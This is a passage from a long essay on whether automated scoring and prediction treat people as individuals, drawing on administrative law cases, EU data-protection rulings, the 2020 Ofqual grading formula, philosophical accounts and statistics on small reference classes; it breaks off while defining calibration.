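Public bodies in the United Kingdom have a more modest duty to listen. If Parliament has given a body discretion, it may adopt a policy but may not apply it so rigidly that it refuses to consider exceptions.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board gave grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid accepted that a large office needs policies, and that these can be precise enough to call rules, provided the office is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". British Oxygen lost because the Board had listened to it.

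The duty therefore requires the office to consider a person's case for an exception, but not to grant it. A welfare office would probably break the duty if it let a model reject applicants and nobody could consider facts the model had missed. It would not break the duty by reading Ruth's hospital letter and still refusing the exception. Private lenders have no such duty, because the doctrine concerns powers that the law gives to public bodies.

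It is less clear whether British public bodies must also treat like cases alike. The UK Supreme Court considered this question in *Gallaher* (2018). The Office of Fair Trading had settled with several companies over alleged price-fixing of tobacco. It wrongly assured one of them, TM Retail, that TM Retail would benefit if another company appealed successfully. When other companies won their appeals, the Office repaid TM Retail's penalty. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without such an assurance, asked for their money back too.

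The Court of Appeal thought it unfair to refuse them, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Carnwath wrote that consistency is generally desirable but that English law does not recognize equal treatment as a separate ground for overturning a decision. A claimant must rely on an established ground, for example by showing that the difference was irrational or that the public body had broken a clear promise. TM Retail had relied on an assurance and the other companies hadn't, so the Office had a rational basis for treating them differently and did not have to repeat its mistake at the public's expense.

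The legal scholar Mark Elliott has argued that equality should be a separate ground of review. Courts apply the irrationality test loosely and seldom find that an official has failed it, so unequal treatment that is unfair but not absurd may go uncorrected. If judges considered equality by itself, they could also develop more precise questions, as they did after they began to enforce public bodies' promises. And equality arguably deserves its own ground because judges call it a fundamental principle.

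Opponents answer that the new ground would add little. A court would ask whether two cases were alike, as judges already do whenever they apply a precedent, and then whether the office had a good enough reason to treat them differently. The existing test already covers whether the reason was rational, and a stricter standard would have judges deciding how the office should use powers that Parliament gave it. Lord Sumption also warned against multiplying overlapping categories.

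The opponents are right about the overlap, but the choice of test still matters to someone like Owen. Suppose a council refuses him a hardship payment after granting one to a neighbor in the same position. Under the present law, he has to show that no reasonable council could have treated them differently. If equal treatment were a separate ground, the council could have to justify the difference. The presumption that unequal treatment needs a justification survived Westen's attack on equality. Owen would also need to know about the neighbor's payment. People have rarely had that information, but an office that decides with a model could search its records for applicants like him.

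### A fixed grid for disability claims

The US Supreme Court let an agency use a much more mechanical method in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). To receive disability benefits, a person must be unable to do any job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. The Social Security Administration used to rely on job experts, who testified at individual hearings about the available work and sometimes disagreed about similar claimants. In 1978 it replaced much of this testimony with a grid. An official assesses a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, then looks up the combination in the grid, which lists it as "disabled" or "not disabled".

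Carmen Campbell was a hotel maid with a back condition. An administrative judge found that she could still do light work. She was 52 and had little education, and the grid classified people like her as "not disabled". An appeals court ruled that the agency had to name particular jobs she could do, so that she could dispute them. The Supreme Court disagreed. The law required an individual finding about Campbell's abilities, but whether suitable jobs existed across the country didn't change from one claimant to the next, so the agency could answer that question for everyone by a rule.

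Campbell could still bring evidence about her own abilities and argue that the grid did not fit her, so the ruling is close to the British duty to listen. It differs from *Lockett*, where the sentencing court had to be free to consider the defendant's circumstances in deciding the whole sentence. Here the Court allowed the agency to separate a decision into parts and standardize those that don't depend on the person.

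The separation isn't always this neat. A claimant with Campbell's limitations and background would have counted as disabled at 55. The agency's regulations tell officials not to apply the age bands mechanically to people close to a boundary, which makes the cutoff less rigid but returns some judgment to the officials. A 52-year-old whose health has aged her by ten years also has to persuade someone that she is describing her own condition rather than objecting to the grid.

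### What is a person owed when a score counts against them?

Courts have had to adapt these ideas to risk scores that no official wrote down as a rule. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. Prosecutors had charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him.

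Loomis argued that because the score was based on how groups of similar offenders had behaved, using it violated his right to an individualized sentence. He also objected that the company kept its method secret, so he couldn't test the score's accuracy. The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give reasons that would support the sentence without it. Reports that include a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

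Loomis was therefore owed a human decision that took account of his own circumstances, but not an explanation of the score. The court thought it was enough that he could check the answers about himself that went into the score, although this would not reveal whether the program weighted them sensibly. Requiring a human decision assumes that judges can consider a score without relying on it too much. *Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023) cites evidence from a survey experiment that seeing a risk score can greatly change which outcome people prefer.

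A Finnish tribunal looked more closely at what went into a score. A lender's automated system had refused a man credit to buy building materials online. The system gave points for sex, first language, age and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The lender had not examined his income or his own payment record, which contained no defaults.

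In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was discrimination. It forbade the lender to continue and threatened a fine of €100,000. The lender argued that its statistical method met its duty to check creditworthiness, but the tribunal objected that the statistics described how other people had paid their debts. It held that the lender should have assessed the man on his own finances. The ruling did not require a person to make that assessment, so a model that used his income and payment record might have been enough.

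Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU rules on automated decisions can apply to credit agencies, even if they only calculate scores and banks decide on the loans. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave the lender her score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

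The applicant was thus owed protection at the point where the decision was really made, including human review where the law permits automated scoring. It isn't obvious when a lender draws strongly on a score. Staff who reject nearly everyone below 60 points do, even if their manual gives them discretion. The question would be harder for a court if staff approved a third of those people after reading their letters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that a company could use an automated decision even where a person could have made it.

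In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025, the Court ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. When she asked the credit agency how it had reached this result, it cited trade secrecy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

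For Ruth, such an explanation might be that she would have got her loan with one missed payment instead of two. She would then know which fact to dispute, but her score would stay the same unless someone could consider why she had missed the payments, so explanations and human review work better together. An explanation would also help Owen, who could compare it with another applicant's to find out whether the lender had treated them alike.

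### The American right to be treated as an individual

American judges often say that the law protects people as individuals and not as members of groups. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, argues that this protection is much narrower than a right to the kind of hearing that Lockett received. Every selection process groups people, such as applicants who did and didn't finish high school, and the law prohibits only certain listed groupings, including those by race and sex. An employer who rejected applicants from St. Louis out of irrational dislike would probably not violate any federal discrimination law.

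Shin divides the right into two principles. "Individual Consideration" forbids a decider to justify treating someone better or worse by an inference from their membership in a listed group. This explains why the employer in *Manhart* couldn't charge women more for pensions. "Individual Priority" forbids a decider to justify such treatment by its benefit to a listed group or to equality between groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees who had failed a promotion test argued that it excluded Black candidates disproportionately. The employer replied that it had gone on to promote minority candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Supreme Court held that these overall figures were no defense to the claims of the employees the test had kept out.

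Neither principle gives Ruth a claim against the lender, because people with two missed payments are not a listed group. The right bars a decider from using some features but lets it classify people by any others as it likes. It also doesn't require anyone to look into a person's individual circumstances.

Starr describes the same body of law as a "prohibition of statistical discrimination". If discrimination is otherwise illegal, a decider can't defend it with a generalization about a group, even an accurate one. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Police had arrested about 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, but the law also burdened the other 98% of young men, and the Court struck it down.

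According to Starr, courts give poor defendants similar protection in criminal cases. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a man on probation lost his job and couldn't finish paying what he owed, so the state sent him to prison. Georgia cited studies showing that poor people are more likely to reoffend. The Court did not dispute the studies but refused to let the state classify him as dangerous by "lumping him together with other poor persons".

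If Starr is right, many of the risk tools that American courts use are unconstitutional. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often defendants have trouble paying bills, and another popular tool covers employment and reliance on social assistance. Starr accepts that these answers predict crime but argues that they add little certainty about any one defendant. Even if a tool correctly assigns a group a 45% risk of reoffending, 55% of the group will not reoffend. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, uses only age and criminal history, yet it has performed well in validation studies.

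The argument from *Bearden* is strong, though not conclusive. The Court also wrote in that case that a sentencing judge may consider a defendant's employment history and financial resources. Starr reads this as being about how to punish a person who can't pay, not as permission to predict crime from poverty, but a court could read it more broadly. Starr found no published decisions in which defendants had used *Bearden* to challenge a risk tool, so judges have yet to choose between these readings.

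Courts have also allowed group statistics in cases where the right to individual assessment is strongest. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, which experts assess partly with IQ tests. Prosecution experts have since raised the scores of some Black and Hispanic defendants, arguing that the tests underestimate people of their race. The higher score can put a defendant above the range for disability and make him eligible for execution. Starr points out that bias in a test's group averages doesn't show that the test underestimated a particular defendant. Binns's college also adjusted scores by group when it added 100 points to every disadvantaged applicant's score, but that adjustment helped the applicants.

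Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, argues that punishment should respond to what people choose to do when they have the knowledge and resources to choose. Risk tools therefore should not count factors such as parental neglect or being a victim of domestic violence toward a harsher sentence. Because this argument doesn't depend on a list of protected groups, it would protect some defendants whom the doctrine described by Shin and Starr leaves out. It would also require more than removing questions about poverty. A sentencing tool that relied only on age and criminal history would have to stop using age, because nobody chooses their age.

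## Can a prediction drawn from other people treat someone as an individual?

Eric Loomis and the Finnish borrower both complained that a score described how other people had behaved. In August 2020, people across England made the same complaint after a formula set the grades of pupils who had not sat their exams. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such a prediction. The English case is a good test of their answers because Ofqual, the exam regulator, published the formula and measured its accuracy.

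The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. In A levels, the exams that largely decide university places, teachers' predictions would have raised the share of top grades (A*) from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

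### From a school's record to a pupil's grade

The formula first worked out how many pupils at a school should get each grade. It started from the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors:

P = c + r × (q − p)

P is the share of this year's pupils who should get a given grade or better, and c is the share of the school's past pupils who did. National records give q and p, the shares expected among this year's pupils and past pupils, respectively, based only on their exam results at 16. The weight r shrinks the adjustment if many pupils have no earlier results on record.

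In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*. The predictions from national records were 6.5% for this year's pupils and 5.2% for the past ones, and r was 0.89. P was therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. The school had 35 pupils, so three of them got an A*, and the teachers' ranking determined which three.

| Grade | Past pupils, 2017–2019 | Pupils in 2020 | Places in the teachers' ranking |
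|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 4–8 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 9–17 |
| C | 28 | 11 | 18–28 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 29–32 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 33–34 |
| Fail | 4 | 1 | 35 |

The pupil in last place failed because a few of her predecessors had. Her own results at 16 affected her grade only by slightly changing the figures for the whole class. Finally, Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

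Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes of fewer than five pupils and blended the two methods for classes of up to 15. It measured class size by an average of current and past pupil numbers that falls closer to the smaller number. A class with eight pupils this year and 24 in past years counted as a class of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

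The results came out on August 13. The process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but 3.3% of all grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, which have many small classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual said that private schools would have had a larger advantage if it had left the teachers' grades unchanged.

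The campaign group Foxglove and Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student, started legal action and urged the government to "grade the student, not the school". On August 17 the government gave way and announced, in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, that every pupil could keep the teacher's grade or the formula's, whichever was higher. The government blamed anomalies that it said Ofqual had not anticipated. Ofqual (2020) told MPs in a written statement that it had expected some anomalies, and that the public had rejected the formula even when it was "operating exactly as we had intended".

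### Would more information have put it right?

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. On this view, relying on statistics about other people is wrong only when the decision-maker ignores better information. A lender would wrong Ruth in this way by refusing her without reading her hospital letter, but might not if they read it first and still refused her.

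On this account, using more data corrects the wrong, at least until the remaining facts cost too much to collect. Ofqual had some excuse for setting aside the teachers' predicted grades, because some schools had predicted more generously than others and it couldn't tell by how much. It had less excuse for merging each pupil's earlier results into a class total. A pupil with the best results at 16 in her school's history could reasonably say that Ofqual had relevant information about her and didn't use it.

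But suppose Ofqual had also added each pupil's address, parents' income and older siblings' grades to the formula. If these facts improved the predictions, Lippert-Rasmussen's account implies that the formula would have treated pupils more as individuals. Many pupils would have felt that it treated them less as individuals. He could answer that they would be objecting to something else, such as the intrusion on their privacy, and he acknowledges that more personal treatment can leave people worse off. Still, judging by their slogan, the pupils don't seem to have been asking for the formula to use more data about their families.

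Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on respect for autonomy, and denies that it means avoiding generalizations. In Eidelson's view, a decider should recognize that people partly shape their own lives through their choices. The decider should therefore give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how someone has used her freedom, and must not predict her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to choose otherwise.

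This account explains that the older brother's grades seem out of place because they result from his choices. It also explains what was wrong with the actual formula. Two years of hard work could move a pupil up her teachers' ranking, so the formula took some account of what she had made of her opportunities. But the grade attached to each place depended mostly on what earlier pupils had done. In a class of 30 where the formula predicted A*s for 1% of pupils, that came to 0.3 of a pupil, so the best student would probably get an A, however good she was. One pupil quoted in Schools Week's *From all Bs to Es* asked how an algorithm could "know the real person".

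On Eidelson's account, the value of more data depends on what the data describe. Coursework and mock exams would have helped, because they are evidence of what the pupil herself had done. Facts about her neighborhood would not have reduced the wrong, and could have made it worse if a very accurate prediction led the decider to treat her future as already settled. The account applies less to predictions that hardly depend on a person's choices. A homeowner whose premium depends on the height of a nearby river may object on grounds of solidarity, but the insurer hasn't overlooked anything she did with her life.

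### Being able to see it coming

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. On her view, crimes by some members of a group don't justify imposing extra burdens on the others. A predictor used in criminal justice must therefore be something people can deliberately control, and they must be able to find out that officials use it. Any unavoidable burdens it still imposes must be outweighed by benefits to the people who bear them.

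Jorgensen doubts that many current uses of prediction in criminal justice meet these conditions. Living in a high-crime area fails the first, because many residents have little real chance of leaving. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs, is a better predictor, because almost anyone who knows the police watch for such purchases can avoid making them.

Her conditions are meant for criminal law, but they fit the exam case surprisingly well. A pupil could not change the grades of people who had left her school in 2017, and she could not have prepared for the formula because Ofqual designed it after schools had closed. Ofqual drew a similar lesson in its statement to MPs, concluding that no grading process would keep the public's confidence unless pupils could "affect their fate" by showing what they could do in a fair test.

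On Jorgensen's account, more data usually makes things worse, because each new variable is one more thing a person has to know about and be able to avoid. Nobody can plan their life around a model with 500 variables. More data helps only when it lets the decision-maker replace a fact people can't control with one they can. For example, a car insurer that replaces age with recorded speed collects more information about its customers but also gives them more control over their premiums.

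One objection is that people will cheat if they know what counts. Jorgensen replies that this matters only when people can easily change the predictor without changing what it is supposed to predict. Applicants to American law schools know that their admissions test score counts, so they practice critical reasoning, which makes them better candidates. Similarly, a borrower who pays on time just to improve her credit score is still paying on time. A forged hospital letter, however, improves an applicant's chances without making her more likely to repay. Jorgensen's reply therefore applies to most of the information on a lender's form, but not to the evidence that someone like Ruth would offer to explain it.

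A harder objection is that giving up useful predictors may harm other people. If a parole board ignores a man's unstable childhood and this makes its predictions worse, some of the extra mistakes may injure people who had no more control over his childhood than he did. Jorgensen answers that a lower average risk of crime can't compensate the particular people who lose their freedom to achieve it. This answer is persuasive about prison but less so about a small increase in an insurance premium, where the burden is light and other customers would have to pay more if the insurer dropped the factor.

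### Schauer's challenge

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that we can only judge people by generalizations. One of his examples was an American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Critics wanted doctors to examine each pilot instead, but a doctor who finds an irregular heartbeat can only say that people with such a heartbeat are more likely to collapse, which is another generalization. Witness testimony, interviews and expert hunches also depend on generalizations, since they are informative about a case only because similar evidence has been a good guide before. Schauer thought we should ask whether a generalization is accurate and whether there is a special reason not to use it, as there often is with race.

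An examiner also infers what a pupil knows about a whole subject from a few hours of her writing. Ofqual tested the formula on results from 2019 and found that its chance of matching a pupil's real grade was in about the same range as an examiner's chance of awarding the grade that the senior examiner would have given. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out very small classes, the formula came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils.

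These figures overstate the formula's accuracy, because the test assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. Even so, they make it hard to believe that people objected only to inaccuracy. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, described the problem in evidence published in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). If 1,000 pupils each had an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them would, in a normal year, have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The formula would also give some of the 1,000 a B, but it would choose them using statistics and the teachers' ranking. All 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, and those given a B by the formula would not have had a bad day.

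One reply to Schauer is that evidence can depend on the person in different ways. If a pupil had learned more chemistry, she would probably have written better answers, but her school's results from 2018 would have been the same. Schauer can accept this, because it is an objection to using the school's record as a variable, and he never claimed that every variable is acceptable. Eidelson and Jorgensen agree with him that deciders may generalize. They disagree with him mostly about who has to justify what. Schauer accepts an accurate generalization until someone finds a particular fault in it. Eidelson and Jorgensen would require the decider to show from the start that the facts it uses reflect what this person has done or could have avoided.

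Another reply concerns how easily new evidence would change the prediction. Jorgensen draws on the philosophical idea that a belief is resilient if further facts would be unlikely to shift it much. Suppose a school's record gives a pupil an 80% chance of an A. A single mock paper could reduce that to 40% or raise it to 95%. After she has sat three real papers, one more would probably change the estimate much less. Jorgensen thinks that the more a decision harms someone, the more resilient the belief behind it has to be. This gives even an accurate decider a reason to gather more evidence, because an estimate can be right on average for a thousand people and still change greatly for one of them with a single new fact.

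### Who should look for the exceptions?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Nobody would include broken legs in such a formula, because they are too rare, but anyone can see that one would keep the man at home.

Ofqual knew that its formula would miss such cases. It estimated that about 0.2% of grades belonged to bright pupils at schools with a weak record, and looked for ways to find them. One sign was a school where one pupil's predictions were far above the mostly modest predictions for the rest. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that only human judgment could confirm such a case. Ofqual therefore relied on appeals, and was exploring ways to tell these pupils on results day that they probably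 had good grounds to appeal.

Binns argues that a model can't deliver individual justice because it only generalizes from earlier cases, so human judgment must have a place in the process. Someone has to be able to step in when a fact turns up that nobody planned for, though a person doesn't have to make every decision.

Schauer's challenge applies here too, since a reviewer who reads Ruth's letter relies on her own knowledge of illness and debt. Binns's argument is stronger if it concerns reasons more than predictions. The reviewer can ask why the lender counts missed payments at all, and whether that reason applies to someone who was in hospital. Knowing how often similar people default doesn't answer these questions.

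Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to have a person decide: that people decide more accurately, that those affected need a chance to take part and hear reasons, that machines fail to give reasoned and individual decisions, or that automation harms society more widely. Because people design the machines and choose their data, he thinks the dispute is really about when people get involved. For most concerns about privacy, discrimination and due process, he would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision."

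Huq gives one example that favors machine decisions and another that favors human review. Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes after pressure from residents, and the people who took over the decisions found far fewer. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who was then denied housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one official took the trouble to look into it.

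Calibration would not have protected Taylor, and it doesn't protect Ruth. The lender's score of 30% for everyone with two missed payments is perfectly calibrated, but it still groups Ruth with people who are unlike her. A right to calibration protects people against a score that is misleading for their group, but someone who is unlike the rest of her group needs a different kind of protection.

### How sure must the decider be?

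Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, try to protect people whom a rule does not fit without requiring a person to make each decision. They argue that when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should start by presuming that the rule does not fit the person. It may impose the harm only after taking enough care to rule out that she is an exception. More serious harms require more care, so a cursory check may be enough when little is at stake.

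Cen and Raghavan require more than individual information, because it can't remove every kind of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from missing facts, such as the reason for Ruth's missed payments, and more data can reduce it. The rest comes from things nobody can know yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to lock up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. The official could have every fact that exists about the baby and still have no justification for locking the child up.

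A simple calculation shows how the harm can affect the evidence required, although Cen and Raghavan don't propose one themselves. Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults, C the harm if she does, and H the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusal causes less expected harm than lending when

p × C > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + C)

A lender that refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 25% in effect treats a default as three times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If Ruth would spend the winter without heating, a mistaken refusal might be as bad as a default. The threshold would then be 50%, and her score of 30% would no longer justify refusing her. Cen and Raghavan would also ask whether the score was based on enough information about her in particular, which no threshold can guarantee.

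A person can invoke the right without proving that the decision was wrong. A judge who set prison terms by tossing a coin would violate it even if the terms happened to be correct. This matters because the people affected often can't prove a mistake. A defendant jailed before trial, for example, can't show that he would have turned up. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, he could argue that the decider had not properly considered the harm, the information about him or the uncertainty. The decider could answer that doing better would have cost too much or harmed others, and the defendant could respond by proposing a workable alternative.

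Their advice to choose the less harmful option when in doubt is harder to follow when both options harm someone. If Ofqual had given the higher grade to every pupil whose grade was in doubt, some of them would have taken university places from others. The government avoided much of this problem in August 2020 by also lifting its limits on student numbers, which few decision-makers can do. Ofqual also could not have reviewed 281,000 lowered grades in a few weeks. If the right varied with the harm, Ofqual might have had to start with the roughly 25,000 results that had dropped by two or more grades.

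### Do reviewers find the right people?

All of these proposals depend on reviewers recognizing exceptions, and the evidence that they can is mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic details.

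Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found something similar in hiring at 15 companies that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones ended up with workers who left sooner. These managers may have cared about qualities other than staying in the job, but the result doesn't suggest that they were especially good at spotting people the test had misjudged.

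Reviewers are better at noticing when a score is badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced incorrect risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

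Together, these studies suggest that people add most to a model's predictions when they have information the model lacks, and least when they only weigh the same facts differently. A lender could therefore require any officer who overrules the score to write down the missing fact, such as Ruth's stay in hospital, and later check whether borrowers approved for that reason repaid. This record would also let an auditor tell individualization from noise when two identical forms received different answers.

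## Does anyone remain alike when predictions grow finer?

A lender that records the facts its officers notice adds fields to its form, and each new field divides its borrowers into smaller classes. One field, for the reason behind missed payments, moved Ruth from a class where 30% defaulted to one where 10% did. With twenty such fields, the lender starts to run out of people to compare her with.

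### How quickly the classes empty

Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of classes into which people can be sorted. Three features make eight classes, and twenty make 1,048,576. With twenty features, a lender with a million past applicants has fewer than one per class on average.

Small classes give poor estimates. If a class holds n people and the true default rate is p, the standard error (the typical gap between the observed and true rates) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows this error for a true rate of 10% and a million applicants spread evenly across the classes.

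| Yes-or-no features | Classes | Applicants per class | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 | 1 point |
| 13 | 8,192 | 122 | 2.7 points |
| 18 | 262,144 | 3.8 | 15 points |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 | No usable estimate |

Ruth's 10% came from a class of 100 people, so its standard error is 3 points and she is fairly safe below the lender's threshold of 25%. If the lender splits her class by age, job and region until four people remain, the standard error rises to 15 points. Even if the true rate is still 10%, there is about a 5% chance that two or more of the four defaulted, and the lender would then refuse everyone like her. Medical predictions have the same problem. In simulations described in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, the plausible risks for one patient often ranged from 0 to 1 when the sample was small.

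Real applicants are spread unevenly across the million classes. If they fell into classes at random, about 39% would share their record with nobody. In practice, homeowners with steady jobs and no missed payments are concentrated in a few classes, and the people without a match tend to have unusual lives and are often the ones individualization was supposed to help.

### Borrowing from other people

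A model can still score a record that wasn't in its data by using data from people with different records. Logistic regression, a common method for credit scorecards, does this by assuming that each feature, such as a missed payment, counts equally for everyone. It estimates one weight for each feature plus a starting value, so twenty features need 21 numbers instead of a million separate rates.

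Other models borrow by taking a weighted average of past outcomes:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) × yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ(x) is the weight borrower i gets when the model scores applicant x. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions and gives equal weight to every past borrower in the applicant's group. A random forest averages many trees. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) uses this to treat the predictions of even very complicated forests as simple weighted averages.

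Suppose a forest has three trees. The first groups Ruth with 50 borrowers who missed two payments, 15 of whom (30%) defaulted. The second groups her with 40 who have lived at one address for five years, 4 of whom (10%) defaulted. The third groups her with 20 who have similar debts, 4 of whom (20%) defaulted. Her score is the average of the three rates, 20%, and perhaps none of those borrowers had her exact record.

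The training program, rather than anyone at the lender, chose these comparisons by picking the questions that best separate past defaulters from past repayers. Two applicants are alike if they give the same answers to those questions. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that decision trees and many related methods are nearest-neighbor methods, which predict from the most similar past cases, but that they learn how to measure similarity from the training data.

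Newer systems do something similar. A tabular foundation model trains on many tables in advance so that it can make predictions from a new one immediately. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined one called TabPFNv2 on 49 datasets and found a stage at which the model concentrated on a handful of past cases. A weighted vote among those cases closely matched the model's predictions (correlation 0.89). Giving every past case the same weight reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common outcome. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) also interprets such weights as a measure of similarity, and uses that interpretation to modify a later version, TabPFN-3.5.

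In individual fairness, people are supposed to choose the similarity measure first and then make the model follow it. Here, training produces the measure, solely to make predictions accurate. This can work against Ruth. Programs that build trees usually stop splitting before a class gets very small, because its rate would be unreliable. If only twelve past borrowers had been in hospital, the program may never split on hospital stays, and Ruth would again be in the same class as Owen.

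### Which group gives Ruth her probability?

A reference class is a group whose observed rate of an outcome is used as one person's probability of that outcome. Ruth has missed two payments, and 30% of borrowers who have missed two payments default. She was in hospital when she missed them, and among borrowers who missed payments in hospital, 10% default. In her town, perhaps 18% of borrowers default. Each figure is correct for its group. The reference class problem, which goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach, is the question of which figure is Ruth's probability.

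Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) explain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that the narrowest class, defined by everything known about a person, contains too few people to measure anything. Somebody therefore has to choose which facts to leave out, and different choices give different answers.

An American court faced this problem when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, whom officers had caught at New York's JFK airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court needed to know the total amount he had smuggled on what may have been eight trips. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) recounts how a government statistician estimated it from other Nigerian smugglers arrested at JFK over the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to other classes, including smugglers living in New Jersey and toll booth operators.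 Each class would have given a different total, presumably close to zero for toll booth operators.

The outcome doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the lender gives Ruth a 30% risk of default and she repays. Repayment had a 70% chance if the score was right and a 90% chance if her risk was really 10%, so one repayment hardly distinguishes the two. Roth and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which it rains on half of all days. No weather record could show whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance was always 0 or 1.

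In a 1942 passage quoted in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He held that each boy is certain either to reoffend or not to, because of causes in his own life. Allport may have been right, but a court that doesn't know all those causes still has to estimate the boy's chances from what it does know.

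Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, write that "truly individual risks do not exist", because a model's estimate always describes a group, however narrow. They also measured how unstable such estimates are for 100 patients with ovarian tumors. When they trained the same kind of model on different samples of 400 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. More data removed only part of this instability. With samples of 10,000 patients the span fell to 4 points, but it was 39 points when they also varied the modelling method, the measurements and the hospital.

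### What calibration guarantees

Since one outcome can't test a score, people test scores in bulk. A score is calibrated if the predicted outcome happens at the stated rate among those who receive it:

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r, for every score r

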